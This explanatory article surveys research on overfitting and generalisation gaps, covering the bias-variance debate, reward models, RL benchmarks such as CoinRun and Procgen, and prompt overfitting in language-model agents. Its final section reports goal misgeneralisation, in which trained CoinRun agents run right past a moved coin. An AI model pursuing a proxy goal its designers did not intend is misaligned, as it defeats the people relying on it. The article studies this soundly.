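Curth argues that the name "benign overfitting" makes no sense because overfitting already implies harm, and that "benign interpolation" would be better. According to an abstract from HLRS, it is often unclear which basic concept is meant by recent terms such as adaptive, benign, tempered, catastrophic and sequential overfitting.

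Ben Recht, a professor at Berkeley, also objects to the theory behind the word. He writes in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* (2025) that the bias-variance decomposition implies no trade-off between bias and variance. Both can be zero, as they are for a fixed guess that happens to be right. Textbooks get a trade-off only by assuming what Recht mocks as "some spooky model complexity lurking around every corner", a ranking of models in which more complexity means less bias and more variance.

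The measurements give Recht some support. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) reports that in common classification and regression tasks, bias and variance can both fall as a neural network gets wider.

Recht's main complaint is that the theory leads to terrible advice. Students learn that a model which fits its training data perfectly won't generalise, that high-capacity models don't generalise, and that good prediction means balancing bias against variance. Recht instead suggests a simpler routine of collecting as much data as possible, splitting off a test set, finding many models that fit the training set exactly, and keeping the one with the lowest test error. Recht admits that finding those models involves "a lot of magic".

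Readers on the forum Tildes discussed the post in a thread, also titled *overfitting to theories of overfitting*. One replied that the trade-off was never meant as a law, but as a correction for beginners, who tend to assume that if fitting is good, more fitting is better. Another disputed that complexity is ill defined and cited the Akaike information criterion, which favors the model with the lowest score. For least squares with known noise, the score is the sum of squared errors divided by the noise variance, plus 2 for each coefficient.

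The criterion works well on the farmer's original curves. An unnecessary coefficient lowers the sum of squared errors by 1 on average and adds a penalty of 2, so the straight line usually wins. On the later example, however, it scores the one-measurement fit at about 21 and the exact fit at 2,002, although their errors on new plots differ by only 0.02. It still picks the slightly better model, but the gap between the scores is no guide to how much worse the other one is. Counting coefficients is therefore a poor measure of complexity in this example. Curth and colleagues have proposed counting the effective number of parameters that a model uses at new inputs, which is lower than at training inputs when the exact fit is harmless. So "ill defined" may be too strong, but the textbooks that Recht criticises certainly don't contain a definition that works for all models.

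Recht's routine also depends on a held-out test and drops only the theory about when to expect trouble. (Choosing the best of many models on one test set raises a separate problem, which Recht thinks people exaggerate.) Recht also recognizes that new conditions can be hard for models. In a passage quoted in the thread, Recht mentions radiology models that failed after someone changed the X-ray machine, and says that benchmarks can't predict performance on new data. On this view, a model's size and its perfect training score are the wrong things to worry about.

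### Overfitting in the training of chatbots

Developers who train language models still use the concept of overfitting to avoid mistakes. A reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers so that it can score new answers. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes training one for a single epoch, or pass through the data, because earlier work had found that reward models of this kind overfit if trained for longer. The model's loss on held-out data was lowest at step 80 of the 94 in that pass.

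Others judge overfitting by eye. An exercise in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has readers fine-tune a small model at several learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and look for the rate at which it "overfits and starts producing template-shaped slop". Readers judge the quality of some answers without measuring the gap between the model's performance on training data and on new data, though this may still be a good way to choose a learning rate.

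*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The developers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people. These models "overfit on validation loss after 1 epoch", meaning that the loss on held-out answers began to rise. Under the rule of early stopping, training would have ended there. But more epochs improved both the score from a reward model and people's ratings, "despite this overfitting", so the developers picked the final version by its reward-model score on held-out data.

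The two results are compatible because validation loss and human ratings measure different things. The loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact words a person wrote, and it rises steeply as that probability nears zero. Suppose the model gives the person's word a probability of 50% at each of two places in a held-out answer, for an average loss of 0.69. After more training, it gives 99% at one place and 10% at the other. The average loss has risen to 1.16, but a model that picks words by these probabilities will now match the person 54.5% of the time instead of 50%. Raters can also score an answer highly when its wording differs from the person's.

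In one sense, the InstructGPT models were overfitted, as their developers measured on held-out data from the same source, but the models were also better at what the developers wanted. The same paper reports that its reward model overfitted in a single pass when the developers shuffled all the comparisons together, because comparisons from the same labelling task were so closely related. The developers treated that overfitting as a fault to fix. A rising held-out loss is evidence about what the loss measures, and whether it matters depends on how closely that measure tracks the developers' aim.

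### How much language models memorise

If neither the gap nor a perfect training score shows how much a model has memorised, one could try to measure memorisation directly. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures, in bits, two kinds of information that a model contains about its training data. Information about the process that produced the data counts as generalisation, and information about the particular dataset counts as unintended memorisation.

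To find how much a model can memorise, they trained models on random data, which has no general pattern to learn, so everything a model stores is memorised. The amount stored grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. On real text, the models memorised until they reached this capacity. As the dataset grew further, the models memorised less of particular texts and generalised more.

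*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated this kind of measurement with random labels on its own small models, in 96 training runs, and got about 0.78 bits per parameter, so the 3.6 figure is not universal. It also cautions that the architecture may be able to store more than any model stored in these runs. The paper studies "grokking", in which a model fits its training examples early and only much later starts to do well on held-out ones, and treats it as a race between memorising and generalising. Somebody who tested such a model too early would find a large gap between its performance on training and held-out examples, which further training would remove.

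At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest that Morris and colleagues trained, could hold about 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. That is far less than the text used to pre-train a modern language model, so most of what such a model learns from that text can't be word-for-word storage. But if a word took ten bits to store, a fine-tuning set of a million words would need only about 0.2% of the model's capacity, so the model could memorise the whole set and still have ample room to learn something general from it.

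## The gap between training levels and new levels in reinforcement learning

For years, most research on reinforcement learning had no held-out test. Researchers trained an agent, a program that chooses actions to earn reward, on an Atari game and reported its score on the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out that the agent always started in the same state and that the same actions always had the same results. A program could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that one such program, Brute, at one time outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

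### Levels in place of examples

Researchers turned to games with level generators to get held-out data. A generator is a program that builds a level from a random seed, which fixes details such as the layout and the position of the obstacles. Researchers can train an agent on levels from n seeds and test it on levels from other seeds.

An agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it picks actions. Let R(π, ℓ) be its expected return on level ℓ, meaning the total reward it collects in one play on average. The level gap is the mean return on the n training levels minus the mean return on fresh levels from the same generator:

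level gap(π) = (1/n) × the sum of R(π, ℓᵢ) − E[R(π, ℓ)].

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives this definition and the one for ordinary prediction in the same form. The training and test terms swap places because a high return is good and a high loss is bad. If we define the loss on a level as minus the return, the level gap becomes the textbook generalisation gap, with levels as the examples.

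The sample size is the number of levels, which can be much smaller than the number of frames the agent processes. An agent that trains for 256 million steps on 100 levels averages 2.56 million steps per level. Even that much varied experience may not prevent overfitting when there are few levels.

### Memorised mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested that hope with small grid mazes, where an agent had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones. The maximum return was 2.1 in every maze. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on new mazes.

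They also adapted the random-label experiment, on which Zhang and Vinyals had both worked. In each training maze, every object's reward changed sign with a probability of one half, and the changes stayed the same whenever that maze came up again. What an agent learned about objects in one maze was then useless in the next, so it could score well only by memorising. The new mazes kept their normal rewards. These are the returns for agents with convolutional networks, a standard type for images, on the simplest mazes:

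| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training mazes | Normal rewards, new mazes | Random signs, training mazes | Random signs, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the training return is perfect in every row, while the gap falls from 2.2 to zero. With random reward signs, the agents memorised 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. Agents trained for a long time on a few mazes still overfitted.

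Atari researchers had tried to catch memorisers like Brute by adding noise to the game. One method, "sticky actions", sometimes repeats the agent's last move instead of making the one it chose. Zhang and colleagues tried sticky actions and random starting positions on the training mazes, and the overfitted agents still scored highly. A fixed list of moves fails after a small disturbance, but these agents responded to the screen and could recover when slightly off course in a maze they had memorised. Only new mazes exposed the problem, and the paper recommends separate test levels even for games that are already noisy.

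### How many levels CoinRun needed

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built a game called CoinRun to measure the gap more precisely in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. They write that because training and test levels come from the same distribution, the difference in performance "determines the extent of overfitting", which uses the word in its strict statistical sense.

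They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, with the same amount of play for each. They repeated everything five times with new training sets and averaged each score over 10,000 plays. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of levels solved, for a three-layer convolutional network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
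|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks have a gap of about 33 percentage points. With 4,000, the simple network still has a gap of 12 points, while the deeper one has a gap of less than 2. An even deeper and wider network did even better, which is hard to reconcile with the old rule that more flexible models overfit more. The test score is again needed alongside the gap, because the simple network trained on 16,000 levels and the deeper one trained on 4,000 have almost the same gap, but the deeper one's success rate on new levels is 8 points higher.

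The number of training levels it takes to narrow the gap varies a lot between games. In a second game from the same paper, where the agent navigates random mazes, the gap was 24 points with 1,000 mazes and 12 with 16,000, and it closed only at 128,000. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which uses a much more complicated dungeon game, reports that the gap became narrow with 1,000 or more training seeds.

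Standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and a penalty on large weights, narrowed the gap in CoinRun. Randomness during training, such as sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one, helped more than any of them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, similar noise had improved scores on new mazes only slightly. Noise during training may therefore reduce overfitting in some games, but a high score on noisy versions of the training levels is poor evidence that it has.

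### Sixteen games

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones. Because repeating these experiments would take too much computation for routine use, they recommended training on 500 levels, or on 200 in an easier version that needs less computation, and testing on the full range of levels.

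One experiment by Cobbe and colleagues imitated the old Atari set-up. The agent played the same levels in the same order every time, moving on when it finished a level and starting again when it failed. Its training score improved steadily, and in most games it became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

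Procgen also departs from the textbook pattern. In many of its games, the training score improved as the training set grew beyond a certain size, whereas in the farmer's example, more data made the training error worse because the curve could absorb less of the noise. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum. With enough levels, an agent picks up general skills that also help on the training levels.

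They add that in some games the gap is small only because the agent plays badly on both old and new levels, like the spam filter that labels every email "not spam". Kirk and colleagues recommend that researchers compare agents mainly by test performance and use the gap as an additional measure.

### Clues in the background

A level gap shows that an agent depends on something peculiar to its training levels, but not what that something is. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives one answer for agents playing *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The agents trained on 47 levels, earning reward for moving right, and then played 11 others. Maps of which parts of the screen most affected an agent's choices highlighted the timer, the scoreboard and background objects such as clouds. These all change as the character advances, so on a familiar level they indicate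 how far it has gone.

An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the target score in training. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Repeated runs differed by around 40, so the improvement is probably real. But it is only about 10%, so the scoreboard explains at most part of the gap between training levels and new levels.

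Observational overfitting occurs when an agent learns to rely on features of its observations that have no bearing on how the game works. In a simple model of how this arises, the picture shows the true state of the game twice. One part, f, shows it the same way on every level, while the other, g, uses a code that differs from level to level. After training on a single level, a policy can read the state from f, from g, or from a mixture with weight α on f and 1 − α on g. All of these policies play that level perfectly, but only the policy with α = 1 can be relied on when a new level changes the code in g.

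So the good policy has no advantage in training score, and the outcome depends on which of the equally scoring policies the training procedure finds. Song and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear version, ordinary training from a random start never removes the weight on g, so a gap is unavoidable. In simulations, they narrowed the gap by adding linear layers to the network. These layers don't expand what the policy can do, but they change which solution training finds, much as extra features did in the double-descent experiments.

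The test detects reliance on g only because g changes between levels. A clue that held on every level the generator could produce would leave no gap, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. CoinRun has such a clue: the coin is always at the far right. An agent that has only learned to run right does as well on new levels as on old ones, and the difference between running right and seeking the coin showed up only when a later experiment moved the coin.

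### Outside the generator's range

Kirk and colleagues distinguish new levels from the same generator from levels that come from a different distribution. Their example is a simulated world with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. There are then three sorts of test:

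- Friction of 0.7 with gravity of 1 is within what the agent has met. A fresh sample of such worlds measures the level gap.
- Friction of 0.5 with gravity of 0.5 combines two familiar values that never occurred together.
- Friction of 1.1 with gravity of 1.5 is beyond anything in training.

Distribution shift would explain poor results on the last two tests, and the level gap would not predict them. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to work on entirely unfamiliar values. Those methods would need something extra, such as built-in assumptions about what can vary or the ability to adapt during play.

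Procgen can't separate these cases because researchers can choose only the seed. They can't, for example, keep the usual layout and make the enemies faster. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue against relying purely on generated levels, and recommend benchmarks that combine a generator with settings that researchers control.

The survey itself uses "overfitting" more loosely than these distinctions. Its opening describes the field's aim as performing well in new situations after deployment while avoiding overfitting to the training environments, and the term there seems to cover all three tests.

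### Newer benchmarks

Procgen is still in use. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows its usual procedure of training on 200 levels and testing on an unlimited supply of others.

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) questions how people read the results by comparing agents with a player that pressed buttons at random on the same levels. In Heist, one of the Procgen games, longer training raised the agents' return on training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels, the agents got 3.00 and random play got 3.15. The agents therefore had a gap of 3.94 between training levels and new levels, though they had learned nothing measurable that carried over.

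Keshari also found that the result can depend on how the agent turns its probabilities into actions. In Miner, agents that sampled actions from their probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels, while the same trained networks scored 0.60 when they always took the most likely action. Random play scored 1.17. These agents had less training than usual, so the contrast may be smaller for stronger ones. But nine of eleven published code bases that tested agents on new levels never set this choice explicitly during testing.

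In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) widened the range of levels by training agents on tens of millions of randomly generated physics puzzles, then tested them on levels designed by hand. The generator could in principle have produced any of the hand-designed levels, but they are not a random sample of its output, so testing on them still involves distribution shift. The agents solved most of the small hand-designed levels on the first attempt and made slow progress on the large ones.

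*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write games, including copies of all 16 Procgen games, and to alter them on request. One variant of the Atari game *Breakout* has narrower bricks and three balls in play. A researcher can now change a named feature of a game with a sentence or two, which provides some of the control that Kirk and colleagues wanted.

Researchers also use generators to train language models on reasoning. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers, and *TRON* (2026) provides 520 for problems that involve images. These programs can produce new problems indefinitely, so a model need never train on the same one twice. The more informative test then uses types of problem that were absent from training.

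Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *RLVE*. They built 400 problem generators, for tasks such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku, and kept 50 out of training. Models trained on more of the other generators, up to 256, did better on those 50. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a test outside the training distribution, which is true if the source is the set of generators used in training. But they picked the 50 at random from the 400, so if the source is the whole collection, each generator counts as one example and the test is an ordinary held-out test.

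## The broad use: overfitted to a prompt or an environment

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes overfitting in two ways in the same chapter. In one place it means training on data "too narrow relative to the downstream evaluations that test generalization". In another, a model memorises its training examples, so its accuracy rises on those and falls on held-out examples of the same task. The first description is broad and the second is strict. (Lambert gives both to distinguish overfitting from over-optimisation, where the fault lies in the measure that training improves.)

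The two descriptions differ on a common problem. Suppose a developer trains an agent with a single prompt template, and the agent does well on new tasks in that template but fails when a user words the request differently. The agent isn't overfitted in the strict sense, because its held-out accuracy never fell, but it is overfitted in the broad sense if the evaluations include requests that are worded differently.

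### The case for the broad use

People who call this agent overfitted can argue that the template's wording is an accident of training, like the weather on the farmer's plots, because the developer could have worded it differently without changing the task. The failure can also develop and respond to remedies much as ordinary overfitting does.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, fine-tuned language models on demonstrations of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. During training, the instructions always told the model to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". In one test, the instructions told it to answer with numbers instead, using 1 for up, 2 for down, and so on. As training went on, success with the new instructions rose briefly and then collapsed to almost zero, while success with the old ones stayed solid. This rise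 and fall resembles the pattern that early stopping is meant to address, in which performance on held-out data improves and then worsens as training continues.

Lin and colleagues then built a fake version of the game, in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring accepted only the old words. The models did about as well there as on the original puzzles, so they were evidently still answering in the old words. They had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed, which had not hurt their performance in training. The models handled unfamiliar names much better when the names varied in training, with each example using four random words for the moves and a prompt that explained them.

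On the strict view this is still distribution shift, because the new instructions could not have appeared in the original training. But if we count instructions as the examples, just as researchers who study games count levels instead of frames, the models had trained on only one example, so the broad use makes sense.

### One situation in four formats

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) define the broad use in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*. They call it prompt overfitting, by analogy with the observational overfitting that Song and colleagues found in games. By their definition, given a set of prompt formats that all carry the same information, an agent trained on one format overfits to it if its expected reward is significantly lower on at least one of the others.

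They wrote four prompt formats. Format 0 lists the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory on separate lines. Format 1 changes the order, format 2 encloses each part in tags, and format 3 puts everything in prose. The agents played two text games, BabyAI-Text and TWC-Medium. In BabyAI-Text, an agent moves around a grid using six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". In TWC-Medium, it tidies a house by choosing from a list of actions, which takes some common sense about where things belong.

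Two Flan-T5 models, with 78 million and 780 million parameters, solved at most 45% of the tidying tasks in prompt format 0 before reinforcement learning on that format, and over 90% afterward. Success fell by over 30% when the prompt switched to format 3, and by a similar amount in BabyAI-Text when it switched to format 2. One agent given format 2 alternated between two actions four times before it found the right ones. Agents trained on each of the other formats also overfitted, so format 0 was not simply the easiest.

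Aissi and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train on all four formats. The other kept format 0 for earning reward but added a contrastive loss, a penalty that pushes the model to represent the same situation similarly in every format and different situations differently. These are the average success rates across the four formats, in per cent:

| Model and game | Before training | Trained on format 0 | Trained on all four | Format 0 plus contrastive loss |
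|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78M, tidying | 28 | 80 | 88 | 94 |
| 780M, tidying | 38 | 83 | 87 | 89 |
| 78M, grid | 25 | 38 | 49 | 52 |
| 780M, grid | 41 | 63 | 85 | 82 |

Training on all four formats made success more even, though the agents didn't reach the peak that others had reached on a single format.

The paper concludes that ordinary fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which seems too strong a claim about the skill itself. In the tidying game, the small model averaged 80% over four formats, so even with a perfect score on the format it trained on, it must have averaged at least 73% on the other three. Before training, it averaged at most 37% on those three. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to the new formats, although a real gap remained. A separate quiz about counting objects supports the conclusion better. Accuracy there was 9% before training, 13% after training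 on one format and 52% with the contrastive loss.

The contrastive loss also used all four formats, so good results on them don't show that it works on new ones. To test that, the researchers wrote a fifth format. The small model solved 92% of the tidying tasks in this format after contrastive training and 77% after training on all four formats. The advantage of contrastive training was smaller for the two larger models they tested, at 6 and 10 points. This is a proper held-out test, but it covers only one new format.

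In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) later tested a related contrastive method in ordinary instruction training, without reinforcement learning, and got less encouraging results. The method's gains didn't transfer from the training distribution to the test distribution, and training on many phrasings improved average accuracy more. Sadrieh also found that a single phrasing is rarely best or worst for every example, so a format's average score can hide large changes on individual tasks.

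### Sensitivity that was there before training

Language models were sensitive to wording before anyone trained them as agents, so a drop in performance on reworded prompts doesn't show that the latest training caused it. Aissi and colleagues have some evidence that the training was the cause. Before training, the 780M model's success rates in the four formats were statistically indistinguishable, and after training on format 0 they differed. Their evidence from the models' internal representations is weaker, because the models grouped prompts by format more than by content almost as strongly before training as after.

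In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents on paraphrased instructions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks whose instructions come from a few templates. They made 6,554 paraphrases of 29 types from 226 instructions. The best agent with 7 billion parameters solved 95.8% of tasks with the original instructions and 61.8% with the paraphrases, a fall of 34 points, or about 36% of the original score.

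General-purpose models of similar size, without this reinforcement learning, fell by 14 and 25 points. They had solved far fewer tasks to begin with, so they lost 43% and 46% of their original success. The trained agent therefore appears more dependent on wording when the fall is measured in points, but less dependent when it is measured as a share of original success. Anyone who says that training increased the dependence has to choose one of these measures and justify the choice.

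Most of the loss came from synonyms, such as "novel" for "book". Given a full list of the objects, the trained 7B models matched a synonym to the right object almost 80% of the time, about as often as before reinforcement learning. But during a task, when the instruction used a synonym, they took the object at only 20 to 56% of the steps where they could, compared with over 90% when the instruction used its usual name. Training had left their ability to match synonyms mostly unchanged, but the skill they gained from it worked reliably only with the usual names.

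Image generators provide a cleaner comparison. *PromptRL* (2026) reports that when prompts were paraphrased, a pretrained generator did as well or better, but one trained with reinforcement learning dropped from 0.92 to 0.81 on the benchmark it had been trained for.

Training on one fixed prompt can also make a model less sensitive to the prompt's wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using a single instruction throughout. The standard deviation of their performance across paraphrases of the instruction fell by 54 to 71% in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but didn't change reliably in an 8-billion-parameter model. So training on a single prompt is a reason to test whether a model depends on that prompt, but it doesn't show that the model does.

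### From one environment to another

The broad use also covers agents that do well in their training environment and badly elsewhere. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained language models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. The environments were ALFWorld, a version of BabyAI, WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and TextCraft (making items in a game). The table shows success on test tasks for a model with 7 billion parameters.

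| | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| Trained in BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |
| Trained in WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |

Training in one environment usually helped a little in the others, by 3.44 points on average for this model. The agent trained in BabyAI was an exception, losing an average of 3.23 points in the other environments. Its score fell in WebShop and slightly in SearchQA, but rose in the other two. The loss in WebShop wasn't permanent, since further training there raised the agent's score to 83.60.

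Xi and colleagues blame BabyAI's interface, which lists the available actions at every step. They think the agent comes to depend on this list and then can't produce valid actions without it. They report no controlled test of this explanation, and their results fit it poorly. None of the other four environments provides such a list, but the agent got worse in only two of them. The pattern was different again for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. After training in BabyAI, its score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 in WebShop and fell from 13.19 to 4.50 in ALFWorld.

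Two Stanford students tested the explanation in a course project. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI twice, once with the list at every step and once with only fixed examples of how to write an action. Both versions improved by about 5 points in BabyAI and kept most of their performance there when the list was missing, which is evidence that neither strictly depended on it. In ALFWorld, both solved about one game in 80, the same as before training, and supplying a list made no difference.

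This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out. A model that solves one game in 80 can hardly do worse, so the project could not have reproduced the fall in ALFWorld, whatever caused it. The students didn't test WebShop, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score had fallen most. They also trained each version only once, and the gain in BabyAI was much smaller than the 25 points that Xi and colleagues had obtained with the same model. The cause of the negative transfer is still unknown.

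### Measuring the gap across a population

Someone who wants to use the word broadly can make the claim strict by naming a population of prompts and treating the training prompts as a sample from it. Let Q be a probability distribution that fixes how often each prompt comes up. Let R(π, p) be the average success of agent π on new tasks when it receives prompt p. Then

prompt gap(π) = (the mean of R(π, p) over the training prompts) − E[R(π, p)], with p drawn from Q.

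This is the level gap with prompts in place of levels. Both terms use new tasks so that overfitting to the tasks doesn't affect the result. If the developer trained with one prompt, the first term is a single score.

Aissi and colleagues report enough to work this out for two larger models they trained on format 0 of the tidying game. Suppose Q consists of their four formats, all equally likely.

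| | Format 0 | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Mean | Gap | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Flan-T5, 2.7B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Llama has the larger gap, but Flan-T5 has the larger single drop, which is what matters under the paper's definition. A weakness of this definition is that an agent counts as overfitted if it does badly on just one format, so testing more formats makes that label more likely. For example, many agents would fail on a Finnish translation of the prompt, even though it carries the same information. The average over Q doesn't increase just because more formats are tested.

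But the average depends heavily on Q. If nine in ten users write in format 0 and the rest are spread evenly across the other formats, Llama's gap shrinks from 0.11 to 0.015. For a company whose own software writes every prompt in format 0, the gap would be zero.

Now suppose that Q covers every format a competent programmer might write. Formats 1 to 3 are then a sample of three new formats. Llama's average on them is 0.15 below its score on format 0, and Flan-T5's is 0.11 below. If we treat the three as a random sample with roughly normal scores, the 95% interval for Llama's gap runs from 0.06 to 0.23. For Flan-T5 it runs from −0.08 to 0.30, so three formats are too few to show that it has a gap. Thousands of extra games in the same formats would hardly narrow these intervals, because the uncertainty comes from having so few formats. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model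 Evaluation* (2026) finds that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the test conditions, and likewise argues for treating prompt evaluation as statistical estimation.

To attribute a gap to training, we also need the same measurement from before training. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. The researchers trained an agent to complete computer tasks without using more access than each task required, using a long prompt that included reminders to do so. They then replaced that prompt with a single line. The agent's rate of safe success fell from 97.63% to 97.39%, while the untrained model's fell from 61.65% to 57.95%. On these prompts, the agent's caution was not overfitted to its training prompt, though it was reasonable to suspect that it was.

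The same method works for environments, but because some are harder than others, it is better to compare gains over the untrained model than raw scores. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained in BabyAI gained 21.79 points there and lost 3.23 in other environments, a gap of about 25 points. The agent trained in WebShop gained 57.91 points there and 4.75 in other environments, a gap of about 53. The WebShop agent's gap is about twice as large, even though it improved in other environments and the BabyAI agent got worse.

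### "Every setting the model may meet"

People who call a model overfitted often have no particular population in mind. They mean that it won't behave the same way in every setting where it might be used. Without a list of those settings and their probabilities, nobody can calculate an average or draw a sample. Success in ten new settings can't refute the charge, because the model could still fail in another. The charge is also true of every model, since every model fails in some setting.

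A defender could reply that developers don't know where people will use their models, and that it would be reckless to ignore the problem until somebody lists every setting. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. In its early experiments, scores in unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. Adding small amounts of irrelevant text to what the agent observed during training improved its results in other environments.

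But to find this out, they had to choose four environments, train agents in one at a time and test them in the other three. Their results also suggest that intuition is a poor substitute for such a list. Training on Sokoban prepared agents for a simulated science laboratory better than training in ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld looks much more like the laboratory.

Even a named list may not be a population in the statistical sense. Zeng and colleagues could draw 50 problem generators at random from their 400, but nobody drew WebShop or BabyAI at random from the environments agents will encounter. An average over five environments describes those five, and applying it to others requires an argument that they are similar in the ways that matter. Developers don't draw their training prompts at random either, and an experimenter may have rewritten a prompt many times before settling on it.

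A critic who hasn't specified a population can still make a smaller claim, such as that the agent fails when a user says "novel" instead of "book". Anyone can check that claim, and the failure may be reason enough not to release the agent. To support the broader claim that the agent is overfitted to its prompt, the critic could run it on a random sample of last month's user requests and on the same tasks written in the training template, then report the difference in performance.

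## The wrong goal in CoinRun: the case for a separate name

The agents that failed on reworded prompts mostly did their tasks badly. An agent can also keep its skills in new conditions but use them for something its designers did not want, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is a CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Bengio and colleagues still use the experiment in 2026 to explain how AI systems become misaligned. If "overfitted" describes the agent in that experiment, it may describe many misaligned systems, and the usual tests for overfitting should detect them.

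### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin always at the far right. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its score should be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, since its standard error is only about 0.3, but Armstrong and colleagues think the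 trained agent may just have been better at staying alive.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues checked more directly whether agents pursue the coin. They trained their own agents on almost 100 million ordinary levels, then moved the coin and tested the agents with it visible and invisible. The average reward was nearly the same in both cases, so the agents were collecting coins by accident.

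To find out what the agent was doing instead, Langosco and colleagues in one test replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time. "Go right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall" or "go to where the coin used to be", although Bengio and colleagues use the latter description.

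Even "go right" may be too simple a description of the agent's goal. Besides its policy, the agent has a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and they did not clearly change when a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so it is hard to attribute a single goal to the agent.

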